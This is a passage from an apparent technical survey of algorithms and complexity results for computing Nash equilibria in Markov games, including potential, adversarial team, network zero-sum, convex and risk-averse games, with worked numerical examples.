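| Ding and colleagues | any with a potential | C⁴NAR/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 40 trillion |
| Ding and colleagues | identical | CNA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 40 million |

The bounds by Ding and colleagues do not grow with the number of states, S, if C is fixed. For Markov potential games, their bound is lower than the projected-gradient bound only if S exceeds C²/(1−γ), which is 1,000 in the example. With a uniform initial state distribution, C can be as large as S.

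Computing a best response takes more work than a gradient step, but not billions of times more. Best responses are the better choice when the game's rewards and transition probabilities are known and the players can update their policies one at a time.

Step sizes larger than the theorems allow often work in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested a game in which eight players choose among four locations and prefer crowded ones. If more than half of the players gather in one place, the game moves to a state with much lower rewards, and it returns only when they spread out evenly. The theorem allows a step size of about 10⁻⁸ for this game. The researchers used 10⁻⁴, and all ten runs converged to an equilibrium in which the players split evenly between the two best locations. With 10⁻³, the method no longer converged reliably.

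### Learning gradients from samples

In the sampled method of Leonardos and colleagues, players estimate their gradients from episodes and occasionally play a random action, as in the method with two step sizes for zero-sum games. The number of episodes needed is of order 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

Zhang, Ren and Li instead have all players keep their policies fixed for a batch of steps, so each player faces an ordinary decision process. Each player estimates the rewards and transitions for its own actions and computes the gradient from these estimates. This also takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, growing linearly with the number of players, but the constants are enormous. For example, consider a game with two players, two actions each, and two states, where a coin toss picks the next state whatever the players do. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10²¹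 steps before each gradient step.

Ding and colleagues reduce the dependence on accuracy to 1/ε⁵. Their sampled method also works with infinitely many states if each player's expected action values are weighted sums of known features. Nash-CA's bound grows as 1/ε³, but it applies only when the number of states is finite.

Learning is harder if players cannot observe the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies this case for games in which each player's actions affect only its own part of the state. Its sample complexity bound is quasipolynomial in 1/ε, because the exponent grows with log(1/ε).

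### Natural policy gradient

A natural policy gradient step multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ πᵢ(a | s) · exp(η qᵢ(s, a)).

In matching pennies, simultaneous updates of this kind spiral away from the equilibrium. In a Markov potential game, they amount to a natural gradient step on Φ, so the potential never falls if η is small enough. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows this and concludes that the players' current policies converge to an equilibrium, but gives no rate. Ding and colleagues point out that the argument covers only isolated fixed points.

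*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of order 1/ε iterations, down from 1/ε². The bound assumes exact values and depends on the gap in value between a player's best and second-best actions. If the gap is 0.001 and the step size η is 0.01, the ratio of the two actions' probabilities changes by 0.001% per step, so it takes 100,000 steps to change by a factor of e ≈ 2.7.

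Ding and colleagues show that the optimistic method of Wei and colleagues, with its slowly changing critic, converges in two-player games with identical rewards as well as in zero-sum games. One choice of parameters works for both cases, so players can use the method without knowing whether they are partners or opponents. The tradeoff is a slow guaranteed rate. With these parameters, the guaranteed average gap after T iterations is of order T^(−1/6) when rewards are identical, so halving it takes 64 times as many iterations.

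### Games with an approximate potential

Xin Guo and others introduced Markov α-potential games in 2023. In these games, when one player changes policy, the change in that player's value and the change in the potential function Φ differ by at most α. Every finite game meets this condition for a large enough α, so the definition is useful only when α is small. For example, a constant Φ works if α is the largest possible gain or loss from one player's change of policy.

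A joint policy that maximises Φ is then an α-Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that does not raise Φ can gain at most α. Best responses in turn still work if players switch only for gains of at least ε > α. Each switch raises Φ by at least ε − α, so the players stop after at most

(range of Φ) / (ε − α)

switches. With a range of 10 and ε = 1, this is 10 switches for α = 0, 20 for α = 0.5 and 100 for α = 0.9. For gains smaller than α there is no guarantee, and the players may cycle.

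If every player's reward is within 0.01 of a common reward, the value of that common reward can serve as Φ. With γ = 0.9, each player's value is within 0.1 of Φ, so α is at most 0.2. The error is also small if every state is a potential game and one player's action barely affects the next state, for example when one driver among thousands chooses a road. In the prisoner's dilemma with memory, however, the gains along the closed loop add up to 27 over four changes. For any Φ, at least one of the four errors is therefore 6.75 or more, so α is at least 6.75.

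Guo and others analyse projected gradient ascent and a smoothed best-response method in which the player with the most to gain moves first. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) adds algorithms for decentralised players, including ones that learn from continuous play and update at different times, and applies them to congestion games.

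### Finding an equilibrium to high precision

The bound on the number of best-response switches is proportional to 1/ε, so each further decimal place of accuracy can take ten times as many. With ε = 0, the players still reach an exact equilibrium, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and none can recur, but this may take exponentially many switches.

The relevant complexity class is PLS, which contains local search problems. The task in each is to find a candidate solution with no better neighbour, given a quick way to score any candidate and to find a better neighbour if one exists. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that finding an exact deterministic equilibrium in potential games with many players is as hard as any problem in PLS. This applies to games with a short description, such as congestion games, in which the delay on a road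 depends on how many players use it. If a table instead lists the potential of every joint action in a one-shot game, the joint action with the highest potential is an equilibrium.

The problem is easier if players can randomise, but it is probably still hard. According to *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020), a follow-up paper proved that finding a possibly mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. This class, also called CLS, includes finding points where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves CLS-hardness for network coordination games too, where each player plays a game with identical rewards against every neighbour in a network. The paper also reports that the problem is CLS-complete for just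 two players with identical rewards if the game is symmetric and both must use the same strategy. These lower bounds also apply to Markov potential games.

Getting close to an exact mixed equilibrium may be even harder. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) places this problem in both FIXP and PLS, but the only known lower bound is CLS-hardness. The paper also shows that, even with three players, an ε-Nash equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium unless ε is doubly exponentially small. Writing down such an ε takes exponentially many digits in the size of the game.

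## Games that combine or extend these structures

Many games are neither two-player zero-sum games nor potential games. For example, partners may face a common opponent, or a player may care about how often it visits each state instead of a sum of rewards. Efficient algorithms exist for some of these games, but each relies on an assumption without which finding a Nash equilibrium is usually as hard as in general-sum games.

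### One player controls the transitions

T. Parthasarathy and T. E. S. Raghavan showed in 1981 that a linear program solves zero-sum single-controller games, in which only one player affects the next state. Suppose player 2, who minimises, controls the transitions. The unknowns are player 1's policy x and a number v(s) for every state:

maximise Σ v(s)
subject to v(s) ≤ Σ x(a | s) r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) for every state s and every action b of player 2.

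The entries of x must also be valid probabilities. For a fixed x, the largest v that satisfies the constraints is the payoff that x guarantees, so maximising over x and v together gives an optimal policy. The program is linear because no unknown multiplies another. If player 1 also affected the next state, the last term would contain products of x and v.

A small change to the A/B game from the section on value iteration shows the difference. In the original game, play continues only if both players choose B. If p is player 1's probability of choosing A, player 2's action B gives the constraint v ≤ (1 − p)(1 + v/2), which multiplies p by v, so the solution involves √17. If play instead continues whenever player 2 chooses B, the constraints become v ≤ p and v ≤ 1 − p + v/2, and the solution is p = v = 2/3.

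Player 2's policy comes from the dual program, whose variables are the expected discounted numbers of times player 2 takes each action in each state. In the example both numbers are 2/3, so player 2 chooses A and B with equal probability. With a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on γ or the number of digits in the rewards.

In a switching-controller game, the player who controls the transitions can differ from state to state. Turn-based games are a special case. Koos Vrieze and others published a finite algorithm for the zero-sum case in 1983. The linear program no longer works directly, because x multiplies v in the states that player 1 controls. But if player 1's probabilities in those states are fixed, only player 2 can influence the transitions, and the program is linear again. An algorithm can alternate between solving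 this program and updating the fixed probabilities from the stage games, much like Hoffman–Karp.

This takes finitely many rounds. In a state that player 1 controls, the future value depends only on the row, so it adds the same amount to every entry in that row. The mixtures of rows that make player 2 indifferent between columns then depend only on the immediate rewards, so there are finitely many candidates. For the same reason, if the inputs are fractions, the values are fractions with polynomially many digits. The polynomial-time search from the section on turn-based games can approximate these values closely enough to round to the exact ones.

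If both players influence the transitions from the same state, the game's value can again be irrational. With general-sum rewards, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when the game has only one state.

### A team against one opponent

In an adversarial team game, the members share a common reward and the adversary receives the negative of their total. With one team member, this is a two-player zero-sum game. If the adversary has only one action, the game reduces to one among the team members, who have identical rewards.

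A team differs from a single player because its members randomise independently. Suppose two members and an adversary each choose A or B, and each member earns 1 if the two match each other but not the adversary. If the members could share a coin toss, they could win half the time. If they choose A independently with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq when the adversary chooses B and (1−p)(1−q) when it chooses A. The best they can guarantee is 1/4, at p = q = 1/2. But the adversary can't hold the team to 1/4 if the team knows its policy in advance. Even against a fair coin, the team wins half the time when both members choose A, so the minimax theorem fails.

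Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm for these games that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, the effective horizon, the number of states and the sum of the players' action counts. Each round has two steps:

1. The adversary computes a best response to the team's current policies.
2. Each team member takes a projected gradient step on its own policy.

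Together, the members' steps raise the team's guaranteed payoff, which in the example is the smaller of pq and (1−p)(1−q). Starting from p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, small steps raise both probabilities until they sum to about 1, then move them towards 1/2.

The adversary's policy does not settle down in the same way. Near p = q = 1/2, its best responses keep switching between "always A" and "always B", and a team member can easily exploit either one. If the adversary always chooses A, a member can raise the team's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2 by always choosing B. The algorithm therefore computes the adversary's equilibrium policy separately, after fixing the team's policies. At p = q = 1/2, the slope of pq with respect to each probability is 1/2, and the slope of (1−p)(1−q) is −1/2. Weighting the two expressions equally makes the slopes cancel, so no member can gain by deviating. In equilibrium,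 the adversary chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each.

In a Markov game, each state s and adversary action b has a constraint requiring the adversary's value at s to be at least what b would yield. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints, and a linear program finds them. Each weight acts as the expected discounted number of times the adversary takes that action in that state, so dividing the weights by their total in each state gives a policy. Writing down the program requires averages over the team's joint actions, which can take exponential time to compute. Kalogiannis and colleagues assume an efficient way to obtain these averages.

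The number of rounds in their algorithm is

512 S⁸D⁴(A₁ + … + Aₙ + B)⁴ / (ε⁴(1−γ)¹²),

where n is the number of team members, B is the adversary's number of actions and D is a coverage factor. For ten states, two members, two actions per player, D = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10³³. The result establishes that the problem is tractable for moderate ε but says little about actual running times. A running time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy is unlikely, because team games include potential games, for which the problem is CLS-hard.

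The equilibrium may also be a poor one for the team. If all three players in the example always choose A, the team never wins, but nobody can gain by deviating alone. Finding the best equilibrium for the team is intractable even in one-shot games with two members and an adversary. The algorithm still works if the members' rewards differ but have a potential. If their rewards can differ arbitrarily, the problem is hard again, because the adversary may have only one action, and the members could then be playing any general-sum game.

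The linear program also requires the game's rules to be known. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) replaces it with a penalty of ν/2 times the sum of the adversary's squared state-action frequencies. As in two-player zero-sum games, the penalty makes the adversary's best response unique, so the algorithm no longer has to recover the adversary's policy separately. In the example, the best response is an equal mixture of A and B when p = q = 1/2. The adversary approaches its best response by policy gradient while the team's policies stay fixed, and then each team member takes one step. The players observe only states and their own actions and rewards.

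The number of samples is polynomial, but the exponents are large. For a general class of problems with this structure, the same paper gives bounds of order 1/(ν²ε³) outer steps, each with 1/(ν³ε²) inner steps. If ν shrinks in proportion to ε to keep the bias small, the bound on the total number of inner steps grows as 1/ε¹⁰.

### Zero-sum games on networks

With three or more players, requiring the rewards to add up to zero does not make a game easier to solve. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if a third player with no choices receives the negative of the other two players' total reward.

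This trick does not work in polymatrix games, which allow only pairwise interactions. The players form a network, and each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. Each player uses the same action in all its games and receives the sum of the rewards. The third player's reward would therefore have to be the sum of one term that depends on player 1's action and another that depends on player 2's, but the players' total reward in a general two-player game does not split this way.

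Yang Cai and others showed that in one-shot zero-sum polymatrix games, as in two-player zero-sum games, coarse correlated equilibria "collapse" to Nash equilibria when each player keeps its own action probabilities and randomises independently. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, extended this to Markov games in which one player controls the transitions in each state. The argument for n players has three steps:

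1. A player who deviates faces the same decision process whether the others correlate their actions or not. Its rewards depend on each neighbour's action separately, and the next state depends on only one player's action.
2. In an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a best response gains each player at most ε. Since the players' values add up to zero, their best-response values add up to at most nε.
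3. The values under independent play also add up to zero, so the possible gains there add up to at most nε. None of them is negative, so no player can gain more than nε.

An algorithm can therefore compute a coarse correlated equilibrium by backward induction and then drop the correlation. The resulting policies depend on the time step. The argument does not cover correlated policies that also depend on the history, such as the mixtures that V-learning returns.

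The collapse can fail when two players jointly control the transitions. In the counterexample of Kalogiannis and Panageas, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to take a reward of 0.05. If both take it in the first step, each loses 0.5 in the second step; otherwise, they choose again. A third player with no choices receives the negative of their combined reward.

Suppose a shared signal picks one of the two players at random in each step to take the reward. Each then expects 0.05 in total, and neither can gain by deviating. If they randomise independently with the same probabilities, both take the reward in the first step a quarter of the time, and each expects −0.081. A player who waited in the first step and took the reward in the second would get 0.05, so randomising independently in this way is not an equilibrium.

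Other efficient algorithms could exist when the collapse fails, but PPAD-hardness makes them unlikely. *Structure and Computation of Equilibria in Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, 2024) shows that without assumptions on the transitions, the problem is PPAD-hard even if no player's reward depends on anyone's action. The transitions can encode the payoffs of any two-player game if each joint action of the two players leads to its own state, where they receive that joint action's payoffs as fixed rewards. A third player again receives the negative of their total. The rewards in each state are constants, so they satisfy the polymatrix condition, but solving the Markov game requires solving the two-player game.

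Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, identify exactly which transitions preserve the network structure when there are more than two players. In each state, the transition must be equivalent to picking one player, the controller, at random with fixed probabilities and letting that player's action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Every possible controller must be a neighbour of all the other players, because its actions affect everyone's future rewards. In all these games, coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria.

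However, Park and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute unless the network is a star, where one central player interacts with all the others and they interact only with that player. For three players who are all linked, the hardness follows from that of two-player general-sum turn-based games. The reduction adds a third player who has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total reward. Only one player acts in each state, so one player controls each state and every reward depends on a single action, which fits the polymatrix form. Any stationary equilibrium of the new game is also a stationary equilibrium of the original.

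In a star with at least three players, only the centre can control the transitions. The outer players can't affect each other's rewards or the next state, so they behave like a single opponent of the centre. The linear program for single-controller games then finds a stationary equilibrium, with one set of probabilities for each outer player. Park and colleagues also prove that fictitious play converges to a stationary equilibrium in stars.

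### Utilities that depend on visit frequencies

In a convex Markov game, which Ian Gemp and others introduced in 2024, a player's utility is a concave function of its state-action frequencies. This can represent goals that are not sums of fixed rewards, such as a robot spreading its visits evenly across a building or a learner visiting the same states as an expert. General-utility Markov games, the subject of *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, also allow a player's utility to depend on the other players' frequencies. For example, a group of patrols could try to match their combined coverage to a target.

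Methods based on state values, such as value iteration, don't work for these utilities, because the benefit of a visit depends on how often the player visits that state overall. Policy gradient methods still work, using the derivative of the utility at the current frequencies as a temporary reward at each iteration. If the robot's utility is the entropy of the fractions of time it spends in two rooms, the temporary reward for a room with fraction d is −log d − 1. A room where it spends 10% of its time has a reward of 1.30, and one where it spends 90% has a reward of −0.89. The robot takes an ordinary gradient step with these rewards, then recomputes them.

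A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain computed from the temporary rewards is never less than the true gain from changing policy. Gradient domination therefore carries over from ordinary decision processes. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* proves this for any number of players and concludes that stationary points are equilibria if play visits every state. This also gives a short proof, using Brouwer's theorem, that an equilibrium exists. The conclusion can fail without concavity. For example, if the robot's utility were d² + (1−d)², which rewards staying in one room, an even split would be a stationary point even though it is the worst choice.

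The efficient algorithms again require zero-sum rewards or a potential. The 2025 bounds of Kalogiannis and colleagues, described in the section on policy gradient methods, cover all two-player zero-sum convex Markov games. Their analysis also improves on the 2024 work on team games by tightening the bound on how far the opponent's penalised best response can shift after a policy change of size δ. The earlier bound was of order √δ, and the new one is of order δ.

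*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* shows that, in games with a potential, simultaneous gradient steps with exact gradients find an ε-Nash equilibrium within on the order of 1/ε² iterations. With a simulator, each of these iterations uses about 1/ε² simulated runs, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. The simulator can start runs from any state and action, so the players don't have to explore by taking random actions. Learning from play alone takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. The simulator bound also covers ordinary Markov potential games, where it improves on the 1/ε⁶ bound of Zhang, Ren and Li.

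If the utilities depend on everyone's frequencies, the players must share their frequency estimates in every iteration. The utilities must also be jointly concave in all players' frequencies, not just in each player's own, because a player's policy also influences which states the others visit. For example, the theory does not cover a utility equal to the product of two players' frequencies.

### Risk-averse players who make mistakes

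The classes so far restrict the game. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) instead changes the players' objectives and obtains an equilibrium that can be computed efficiently in every finite-horizon Markov game.

Their players are risk-averse. Each evaluates its policy as if an imaginary adversary could distort the opponents' policies, at a cost that rises with the distortion. One such measure values an uncertain reward R at

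−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τR)],

where a larger τ means more risk aversion. If an action pays 0 or 2 depending on an opponent's coin toss, its value is 0.57 for τ = 1, compared with an average of 1. The players also choose imperfectly. Each receives a bonus for spreading out its probabilities, for example β times the sum of their logarithms, so it never rules out any action completely. A joint policy from which no player gains under these modified objectives is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

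Neither change is enough on its own. Risk aversion can even destroy useful structure, since a zero-sum game may stop being one when both players adjust for risk. But if there is enough of both, computation becomes easy. For two players with the risk measure and bonus above, the general condition reduces to

β₁β₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1.

The condition does not depend on the rewards. The proof treats the imaginary adversaries as additional players. Coarse correlated equilibria of the enlarged game then collapse to the desired equilibrium, as in network games, so low-regret learning algorithms can find it. In a Markov game, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, solving a modified stage game in every state. The players can also be risk-averse about random transitions. With a simulator, the algorithm samples every joint action and solves the estimated game, so the number of samples still grows exponentially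 with the number of players.

Mazumdar and colleagues argue that these equilibria also describe people better than Nash equilibria do. For each of 13 two-player games from laboratory experiments, they found parameters within the tractable range that reproduce people's average play to within 1%. But they chose the parameters to match each game, so the close fit shows that the model is flexible but not that it can predict behaviour in a new game.

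However, players may have a lot to gain by deviating in the original game. If τ = 1 for both players and their values of β are equal, β must be at least 1. At β = 1, a player choosing between two actions, one of which always has a payoff 1 higher than the other, picks the worse one 38% of the time. One of the paper's objections to coarse correlated equilibria is that they can include actions that are always worse than another, but its own equilibria with this bonus also include such actions.

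Raising τ to 10 allows β = 0.1, which reduces the share of such mistakes to 9%. However, the players then become so cautious that they respond less to what their opponents actually do. As β goes to zero and τ grows to compensate, each player approaches the policy with the best worst-case payoff. In the stage game from the section on general-sum games, A–A pays 3 and 1, B–B pays 1 and 3, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the limit, player 1 chooses A with probability 1/4 and player 2 with probability 3/4, and each expects 0.75. Either player could get 2.25 by deviating alone, player 1 by always choosing A and player 2 by always choosing B.
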